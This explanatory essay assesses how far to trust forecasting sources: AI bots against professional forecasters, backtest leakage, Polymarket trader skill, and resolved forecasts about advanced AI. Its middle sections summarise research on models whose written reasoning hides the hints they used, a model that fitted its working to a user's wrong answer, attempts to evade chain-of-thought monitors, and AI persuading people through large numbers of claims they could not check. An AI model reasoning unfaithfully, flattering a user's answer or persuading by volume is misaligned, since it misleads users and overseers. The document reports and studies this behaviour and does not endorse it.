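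| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 70% |

The intervals up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*. Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the professionals finished the latest season ahead by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The p-value also implies the rough interval in the table's last row. That interval excludes a lead close to the one the professionals had in mid-2025, but either team could still be modestly better.

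Good Judgment's remark in July that the professionals were winning these contests "by a large margin" is therefore out of date. The professionals have finished ahead every season so far, but their last two leads were too small to mean much.

People still have an edge over bots individually. When Wilson also ranked each forecaster separately, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Combining ten bots seems to make up most of the difference.

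Adding more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, about as badly as the top ten had in 2024. The median weights every bot equally, and most were presumably much weaker than the top ten. Condorcet's result fails for the same reason when each new juror is less reliable than the last. It is better to select bots on past accuracy before combining their forecasts, as the Good Judgment Project did with people.

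The spring analysis gives some idea of where the improvement came from. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning they were set to do, and the bot with more reasoning won in every pair. Changing the search service made no clear difference. In mid-2025, a plain bot that put one standard prompt to an OpenAI model came second out of 96, but by spring 2026 the best plain bot was 18th out of 173. The builders' additions, such as extra research steps and combining several models' forecasts, had begun to help. Seven of the top ten builders were hobbyists.

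### First place in a public tournament

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with mostly human entrants. In August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he thought they were close. He works with Preseen, a company whose bot came third in the spring Cup, but he compares these placings to exhibition results and doesn't think they prove that bots are as good as the best people.

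His caution is justified, because rank in the Cup depends partly on how many questions a forecaster answers. In spring, a Metaculus bot running an ordinary Claude model came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. But most people answer only some of the questions, while a bot never skips one for lack of time. According to Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026*, only 54 forecasters answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot ranked 33rd among them too, in the lower half.

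Profits would be stronger evidence, since a trader has to beat the market price, not just repeat it. Astral Codex Ten reports that one founder's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that another company said it had beaten the stock market by 25%. Its author, Scott Alexander, believes them. But founders whose systems lost money are less likely to mention it at a conference. A trading program can also make money by reacting to news a few seconds before everyone else, which doesn't help someone who needs a forecast for next year.

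### How backtests leak the answers

Live tests take months, so developers often backtest instead, and a backtested forecaster can see the answer in more ways than one might expect.

Most obviously, the training text may contain the answer. If a model finished training in 2025, its training text may include the result of a 2024 election. Developers try to use only questions that resolved after training ended, but Karger and colleagues point out that developers usually estimate that date from the main body of training text, and that later rounds of training can add newer facts.

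Web search can hint at the outcome of an event even when the articles predate it. Suppose someone tests a model on whether Israel would attack Iran and lets it read only articles from before the attack. According to a comment quoted in the forum discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming*, search engines rank articles that predicted the attack higher because they turned out to be right, while many that argued the opposite disappear.

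The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. For example, Metaculus's long-running questions that resolve well before their deadline mostly resolve "yes", so a system that always answers "yes" would score almost perfectly on them.

In 2024, researchers announced a system under the title *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. Danny Halawi, who had built an early forecasting system, reported that the result didn't hold on a different set of questions. He also thought the claimed end date for the model's training was probably wrong.

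Alur and colleagues were more careful in testing the AIA Forecaster, Bridgewater's system of several agents and a supervisor. To limit leakage, they tried to keep later news out of its searches. The system matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench questions. They reported that it was less accurate than the market price on a harder set of questions from actively traded prediction markets. Combining its forecasts with the market price gave more accurate predictions than the price alone, so the forecasts added information to the price.

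That pattern is believable, partly because it doesn't make the system look good. But the backtest showed parity with superforecasters in 2025, and live tests showed nothing similar until 2026. Bridgewater's system may have been ahead of its rivals, or a little information from after the forecast dates may have leaked into the backtest. A user can't tell which from the backtest, so it is safer to treat a backtested score as the most the system is likely to achieve live.

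### Will AI pull ahead of trained forecasters?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible. If an election is close to a coin toss on the available evidence, nobody can expect to pick the winner much more than half the time, and they think good human forecasters are already near the limit of possible accuracy.

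As of December 2026, the prediction still holds. The professionals on Metaculus, who are a trained team, haven't lost a season. Cassi leads the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions by only one index point, and those superforecasters were working largely alone in 2024. Many of the questions in both tests are unrelated to geopolitics, which makes the evidence less direct.

But the prediction now looks less safe, because bots went from 20 points behind to roughly level in about a year. If people are near the limit of what anyone can predict, the bots should stay about level with them; otherwise, the bots should pull clearly ahead over the next few seasons. One or two more narrow results either way wouldn't settle which is true, because a season's score can easily be off by several points.

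People may keep an advantage for longer on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. These are often the questions decision-makers care about. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. This fits the models' frequent failures on the condition check in the consistency tests. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but wouldn't guess whether they had passed the average smart person. The Institute is working on a benchmark to find out.

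## What is seen when researchers look inside

A score shows how accurate an aggregator has been but not why, and a user needs some idea of why to judge whether it will be accurate on a new kind of question. For markets, *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) still called the exact mechanism unknown. The usual explanation was that prices average many people's beliefs, so random errors cancel out. Researchers have since been able to check who moves prices on Polymarket, because it records every trade on a public blockchain.

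### The skilled 3% on Polymarket

In the working paper *Prediction Market Accuracy*, Gomez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 1.72 million Polymarket accounts that traded $13.76 billion between 2023 and 2025. They concluded that about 3% of the accounts are responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer.

To find those accounts, they had to separate skill from luck, because profit alone is a poor guide to skill. Nechepurenko (2026), who has developed a rival method, describes theirs in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*. For each account, they kept the events, sizes, prices and times of all its trades, but chose at random whether it had bought or sold. All the trades on one event changed direction together. They repeated this 10,000 times and called an account skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of the random versions.

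Suppose an account placed equal bets on ten events at 50 cents and won nine. Choosing the side of each bet at random would do at least as well about 1% of the time, so the account passes. An account with eight wins just fails, because random choices would do at least as well 5.5% of the time. An account that made $90,000 on one event and roughly broke even on the rest also fails, because about half of the random versions contain the same big win. This helps explain why only 12% of the biggest winners passed, as The Jerusalem Post reports.

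| Group | Result | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | Beat at least 95% of random versions | 3.1% |
| Lucky winners | Made money, but chance could explain it | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | Lost money, but chance could explain it | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | Did worse than 95% of random versions | 6.4% |
| Market makers | Earned money by quoting prices to others | 0.1% |

The 3.1% is weak evidence by itself, since about 5% of unskilled accounts with enough trades would pass such a test by luck. A second test, on events the researchers had set aside at random, provides better evidence. Of the accounts that passed the first time, 44% passed again, compared with about 10% of skilled mutual funds in similar studies. About 60% of the lucky winners lost money on the second set. The skilled accounts' trades also predicted the next price change and the final outcome, and prices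 were closer to the outcome when these accounts did more of the trading.

If Nechepurenko's description is right, however, a trader can pass the test through habit rather than skill. Suppose he always bets against contracts that cost 10 cents and are worth exactly that. There is a 35% chance that none of his first ten events happens, which would give him ten small profits. Only one random version in 1,024 would match that, so he would count as skilled. He may well pass again on other events, because he has the same habit there. Some of the 3% are probably traders like him. But his trades wouldn't predict the next price change, so the group as a whole does seem to have real information.

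Other traders profit by getting good prices. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* describes research in which automated traders picked the right side only 49.9% of the time but together earned $133 million. A trader who keeps buying contracts worth 50 cents for 48 will make money without forecasting better than the market does.

*Whether Is Not When* (2026) separates Polymarket traders' skill at predicting whether an event will happen from their skill at predicting when. It estimates that 1.4% to 3.8% of 13,241 active accounts had real skill at timing, and that almost none had real skill at predicting whether. Of the accounts picked out on the earlier half of the data, 22.5% did significantly well on the later half, against 9.0% of the others. This test is harder than the one that gave the 44% result, which mixed events from the whole period. Adding the skilled accounts' trades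 to current prices did not improve predictions of whether an event would happen within days. A user therefore gains nothing by following these traders, because the price already reflects what they know.

### Where the skilled traders' money comes from

In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram writes that the majority of traders do not improve accuracy and that their losses fund the informed minority. Those losses are a reason not to dismiss the majority. *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”* (2024) argues that every winner in a prediction market needs an equal and opposite loser, and that the platform also takes a fee. If only skilled traders took part, most of them would expect to lose and would leave.

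So far, prediction markets have kept attracting people who lose money. More than half of the accounts that bet on the U.S. midterms on Polymarket lost money, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. Overcoming Bias' *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch* describes such people as a free subsidy, which an organiser can replace with a direct one when a question is too dull to attract them.

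More money doesn't guarantee better prices, though. In *Is Liquidity Related to Prediction Market Efficiency?* (2007), the economist Paul Tetlock (not Philip) found that easier trading on TradeSports, an exchange for sporting and financial bets, did not reduce pricing errors and sometimes increased them. His explanation is that people who leave standing offers to trade unwittingly bet against better-informed traders, and their offers slow the price's response to news.

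Kalshi's data from the 2024 presidential election also fit the marginal trader hypothesis. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) estimated each trader's party from how their home area voted. Among casual traders, the share backing a given candidate differed by about seven percentage points between the parties. Among traders with more than 100 trades, who set the prices, the difference was zero.

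The exchange's track record is as good as before, but someone who trusted its prices as the wisdom of a crowd can no longer justify that trust with arguments about large numbers of independent judges. She needs the market to include a few people who know something about the question and have enough to gain from trading on it. The number of traders matters mainly because a larger market is more likely to include such people. If 3% of traders were skilled and joined markets at random, a market with 27 traders, the average in the Manifold experiment, would have a 44% chance of containing no skilled traders. With 100 traders, the chance would be 5%.

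Skilled traders don't join markets at random, and their skill may not transfer between subjects. Sport and crypto make up 79% of Polymarket's markets, so a trader who is quick to read basketball injury reports can pass the test without knowing anything about AI. When Nechepurenko wrote in May 2026, Gomez-Cram and colleagues had not released results by subject or a list of the skilled accounts, so outsiders couldn't check whether any skilled account had traded a particular contract.

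### Bias, information and noise

Poll forecasters leave no record of trades, so researchers have to infer what makes them accurate from their forecasts and the outcomes. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, do this with a model in which every event has a hidden total of all the clues for and against it. The event happens if the total is above zero. A forecaster sees some of these clues mixed with irrelevant ones, and adds up what she sees. Bias is the amount by which her total is too high or too low on average. Information is the covariance between her total and the real one, meaning how far they move together. Noise is the rest of the variation in her total. The model assumes that she is unaware of her bias and noise, so she turns a total of z into

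probability = Φ(z / √(1 − information))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

Suppose a forecaster predicts events that happen half the time, and her information level is 0.5 out of a total of 1. If she has no bias or noise, 92% of the events she gives a 92% chance will happen. If she has a noise level of 0.5 and no bias, only 72% will, because part of what persuaded her was irrelevant. If she has an upward bias of 0.5 and no noise, 76% will. Over many questions, bias shifts all her forecasts in one direction, while noise scatters them and usually makes them too extreme.

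The Good Judgment Project tried three ways of improving forecasters: training them in probability, putting them in teams, and selecting the best as superforecasters. All three were meant to reduce bias. In remarks quoted by Commoncog, Satopää says that only teamwork reduced bias, but all three reduced noise, and that the reduction in noise accounted for about half of the gain in accuracy. Teamwork and selection also increased information. Good Judgment's *Want better forecasting?* also identifies lower noise as superforecasters' greatest advantage over ordinary forecasters. It adds that they were less biased, possibly because they worked in teams.

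Satopää and colleagues later applied the model to ways of combining forecasts, using questions that were open for up to 180 days. A month before the outcome, averaging the forecasts of untrained people improved their Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by 0.02 by adding bias and losing information. Near the end of a question, when news reached some forecasters before others, a more complex formula gained more from pooling their information than from correcting bias. When the outcome was further off, it gained more from correcting bias, probably because the forecasters had little separate information to pool.

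That is a reason for caution about very distant questions, where a panel may mostly be averaging different readings of the same public evidence. Steady, careful judgement probably carries over to a new subject, so superforecasters' answers about AI should contain less noise than other people's, but they could still share a bias. Users can see noise in the scatter of forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, but they need a set of resolved questions to estimate bias. For a one-off catastrophe, users can therefore check for noise, which superforecasters are best at avoiding, but not for a bias that could mislead all of them.

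The same breakdown applies to language models. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares copies of a model trained with different scoring rules as the reward. The copy trained on the Brier score gained the most information, and its noise hardly changed. With two of the other rules, noise increased and offset part of the gain. Averaging several runs can remove some noise, so a noisy model with more information may be the better choice for a user who can run it several times.

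### Tracing one answer through a language model

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model computes a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024. They built a more readable approximation of parts of the network. Its units, called features, each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For each answer, they mapped which features had strengthened or weakened others.

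When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step in reaching its answer.

In another case, the model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. In a third case, the researchers gave the model a hard calculation and a wrong answer that the user claimed to have found. The model wrote out plausible steps, but tracing showed that it had chosen an intermediate number to fit the user's answer. A forecasting system that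 sees a market price could likewise reason backwards from that price.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those explanations covered only part of the computation. Most of the prompts were a sentence or two long. FutureSearch's 7% estimate for halving the rate of colds drew on 212 sources, and a full tracing would have to follow each one's effect through many pages of text. For now, researchers can use tracing only to answer narrower questions, such as whether a model used a certain fact.

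### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

Reading a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is much easier than tracing its features. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

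Tamera Lanham and colleagues compared models' answers with and without written reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). On three of eight tests, the reasoning changed fewer than 10% of the answers, but on a test of algebra problems it changed more than 60%. Two papers from 2026 deal with the cases where it changes little. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* is about detecting and altering answers that a model has settled on before writing out its reasoning, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* is about written reasoning that has no effect on the answer.

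The low percentages for hints may understate how much a model's written reasoning reveals. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues that a model can use a hint without writing anything down, but often can't do a long calculation that way. When it needs to write out the steps, the text has to contain much of the calculation. More reasoning also improved the bots' forecasts on Metaculus, though that doesn't mean the text accurately reports how they reached them.

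A forecast probably combines reasoning that happens in the text with reasoning that doesn't. The arithmetic on a base rate may happen in the text, while the decision to go from 12% down to 7% "given recent developments" may not. A user can run a rough version of these tests without seeing inside the model. She can copy the reasoning into a new session, change the base rate from 5% to 20%, and ask for the final probability. If the answer hardly moves, the forecast depended less on the base rate than the text implies.

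### Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

Few readers will go to that trouble, and most will judge an explanation by whether it convinces them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite debaters, four of them world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

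The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with only 75% for the number of accurate claims.

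People were also very bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of false claims they heard correlated at just 0.05 with their sense that the other side had made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that they had learned a lot.

An explanation supports a forecast only if good forecasts come with convincing explanations more often than bad ones do. If a system's explanations convince a reader 80% of the time whether the forecast is good or bad, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should not change her mind. Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed their models to persuade. Nobody gives a forecasting system that instruction, but further training on people's ratings can still favour convincing text, and a list of 212 sources impresses readers in much the same way as a stream of claims.

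Checking a few claims is more useful than reading all of them. If one claim in ten is false, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one false claim. Waiting before acting on an AI's explanation also helps, because its effect fades. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### When a good record will stop holding

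Partly understanding how an aggregator works seldom changes how far to rely on it for the kind of question it has already answered well, because its track record covers those questions, but it helps when conditions change. Suppose an exchange's prices are typically 2 percentage points off in the 90% of its markets where skilled traders are active, and 15 points off in the rest. Together these errors add only about 0.003 to the exchange's expected Brier score, which hardly anyone would notice. But a user who knows that her contract has attracted no skilled traders should expect its price to be about 15 points off.

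*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that prediction markets on whether people will achieve their own goals, such as finishing a project by a certain date, overestimate how often those people succeed. Even on a site as well calibrated as Manifold, an error that many traders share can survive if few informed traders bet against it. Contracts on whether an AI company will meet its own deadline could be overpriced for the same reason, unless sceptics have enough to gain from selling them.

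For language models, the clearest warning so far came from comparing inputs with outputs, which showed that GPT-4.5 was copying market prices on ForecastBench. Examining the computation may eventually give warnings about single answers. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), Zheng Zhao and colleagues traced a model's steps on logic and arithmetic problems and trained a program to recognise the patterns that came with mistakes. The program could often identify a wrong step from the trace alone, but the patterns differed between kinds of problems. Researchers could train a similar program for forecasts about advanced AI only after a good number of those forecasts had resolved, because it would need examples of bad ones.

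## How the aggregators have done on questions about advanced AI

Enough forecasts about AI have resolved to show that forecasters tend to underestimate progress, but not enough to establish that any source is reliable. Most of these forecasts covered one to three years, and the people who did best on them disagreed about the long-term dangers of AI.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

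In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and debate. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

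By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
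| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group did well, but the experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions. The four results are not independent, because they all depended on how fast language models improved, and a single misjudgement about that could have caused all the superforecasters' errors. In that case, the four results provide little more evidence than one, and favour the experts' probabilities by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if the results were independent.

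The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The real cost was $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' median forecast was 60 times the amount captured, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. So the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and were closer in AI, where change was fast. The climate experts and the AI experts were presumably different people, but the comparison makes it harder to attribute the AI experts' lead to knowledge alone.

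The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been around the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Still, for a three-year forecast of something measurable, extending the current trend is a sensible first step before paying for a panel.

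### Near-term accuracy and views on catastrophe

The tournament's organisers had hoped to use the resolved questions to find out whose long-term estimates deserve more trust. They divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

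Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of skill, so the study could have missed a modest correlation. But its result removes the most obvious way of choosing between estimates that are very far apart. In a separate Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, the concerned participants, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

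Without a track record that favours either group, a user might combine the two figures, but the result depends on the formula. The plain mean is about 10%. Multiplying the two groups' odds and taking the square root, another common method, gives 1.7%. Even if the user gives the sceptics 90% of the weight in a plain average, she gets 2.1%, and nearly all of that comes from the concerned group's figure. Small differences in how much she trusts the concerned group therefore affect the average more than the sceptics' figure does.

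The 22 participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds most. This is sensible, but one answer to such a question can be much stronger evidence than the other. For example, one tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the odds shift towards the experts by a factor of 9, but if he doesn't, they shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

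Two well-known AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had tied their disagreement to the Mathematical Olympiad. According to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic about AI, put it above 16%. The result favours Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1 on how fast AI would learn mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will be dangerous, because someone can be right about the speed of progress and wrong about the danger.

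### Forecasts for 2025

A later survey for AI Digest, a website about AI, asked about a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI's progress by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
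| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

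These forecasts of benchmark scores were good, given how far most scores moved, though OpenAI's o3 model raised two of the starting values while the survey was open (FrontierMath to 24% and SWE-Bench Verified to 71.7%). The forecasts of effects outside the laboratory were much worse. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern by a factor of three.

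The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three areas. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, about what someone would get by always answering 50%, but three questions are too few to judge any forecaster by.

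Most respondents with experience in AI were fairly new to the field, and they expected rapid progress. Half thought that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would exist by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They still underestimated revenue by half. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, which agrees with the tournament's result.

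It is unclear whether a crowd of AI enthusiasts forecasts AI better than superforecasters do, because nobody gave both groups the same questions at the same time. The enthusiasts had to look ahead only one year, while the superforecasters had to look ahead nearly three. The enthusiasts also made their forecasts after two years of rapid progress that the tournament's participants had not seen.

One superforecaster's reasoning suggests why superforecasters tend to make lower forecasts. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains why he expected self-driving cars to spread more slowly than the average expert did. He compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies have to deal with regulations and physical obstacles one city at a time. This is a good argument about cars, but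 chatbot subscriptions and coding tools don't need a city's permission, and the revenue figures show how fast such products can spread.

### The expert panel and the Millennium Prize Problems

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs monthly surveys of a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Most of the panel's forecasts are for 2027, 2030 and 2040, so few have resolved.

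In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts' median forecast was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

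AI did it about a year later. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on the list (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next day.

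This outcome alone doesn't discredit a forecast of 10%, but the reasons behind the forecasts are more revealing. Panellists with low forecasts often cited the base rate. One solution in 25 years is 4% a year, which gives about 9% by the end of 2027, close to the panel's median. That rate came from human mathematicians working without much help, and it stopped being relevant once AI could do the work. Some panellists also argued that current systems could only apply known techniques and would need an entirely new design to do more.

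Others were partly forecasting when the prize would be awarded, although the question as worded was only whether AI would help solve a problem. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so several panellists thought the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible however good AI became. The 10% figure therefore understated the panel's view of AI's mathematical ability.

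The experts also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. A quarter of them gave 20% or more for 2027, and a tenth gave at least 44.5%. One event isn't enough to show that the experts who gave higher probabilities are better forecasters, but if they also do well on the next dozen questions, the Institute could give them more weight, as the Good Judgment Project did with its best volunteers.

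On another question, the superforecasters expected the fastest progress. In a later wave, the panel estimated when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median estimates of 2028 from the superforecasters, 2030 from the experts and 2033 from the public. The Institute published these figures in February 2026, and by July several systems had roughly matched the superforecasters' score, so even 2028 may prove too late.

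Many superforecasters expected an early date because the human score was fixed and, with enough entries, one AI system would eventually pass it by luck. They understood both the subject and how the question would resolve, while some forecasters on the Millennium Prize question misjudged one or the other. Whether forecasters understand both is a better guide to whose answer to use than whether they are called "superforecasters" or "experts".

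### AI questions on Metaculus

A forecast can be right and still give a poor idea of what is coming. Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023) had a deadline at the end of June 2025. Its 87 forecasters gave a final probability of 0.1%, and the question resolved "no", so their score was nearly perfect. Yet OpenAI's solution came only 14 months after the deadline.

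The site also asks when an AI will solve such a problem on its own and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's proof doesn't meet those conditions because he worked on it with Claude. In January 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2033, with a 39% chance of it happening before 2030 and a 7% chance of it taking until after 2070. Only 14 people had answered, so two or three more answers could have moved the median by years.

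Questions that attract more forecasts have a different problem. The economists Andrews and Farboodi (2025) followed several of them in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a study of financial markets. The community's probability that an AI with human-level intelligence would exist before 2040 rose steeply and almost without a break in the first half of 2022. It rose again after ChatGPT appeared, and by autumn 2023 it was consistently above 95%.

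If forecasters use their information well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who expects her probability to be higher next month has a reason to raise it today. A long series of small rises can mean that a crowd is reacting too slowly or that the news kept favoring the same outcome, and a single question isn't enough to tell which.

Participation is also lowest on some of the most consequential questions. By June 2026, more than 1,900 people had forecast when general AI would arrive, but only 344 had forecast how long superintelligence would take to follow a weaker form of general AI, and 144 had forecast when the world economy would first grow by more than 30% in a year.

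### What interest rates might reveal

Far more money depends on the price of government bonds than on any prediction market, and some economists have looked to bond prices for answers about advanced AI. In a paper first posted in January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that investors who expected AI to transform the world would push up long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

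They give two reasons. If people expect AI to make them much richer, an extra dollar in the future is worth less to them than one today, so they save less. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they also save less, because they won't be there to spend the money. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings. In a simplified form of the model in Andrews and Farboodi's version of September 2025, this becomes

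real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + annual probability of extinction

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If expected growth rises to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. But it also rises to 11% if growth stays at 2% and the annual risk of extinction is 8%.

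By this argument, moderate long-term rates are evidence that investors expect neither explosive growth nor extinction any time soon. In support of it, Chow and colleagues compared countries and found that real rates tended to be higher where people expected more growth. Several earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or measured inflation differently, had found a weak or even negative relationship. Even if the argument is right, greater uncertainty about the future could push rates down by leading people to save more as a precaution.

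Nobody can collect on a bet on extinction, which weakens the case for trusting the price, even though the theory relies only on people saving less. Suppose a bond pays $100 in ten years and costs $82, which is a real rate of 2%. A trader who believes that extinction has a 1% chance each year thinks the bond is worth only $74. She can borrow the bond and sell it for $82. If the world ends, she never has to return it, but she gains only if she has already enjoyed spending the $82. Otherwise, she profits only if other investors come to share her fears and the price falls before extinction.

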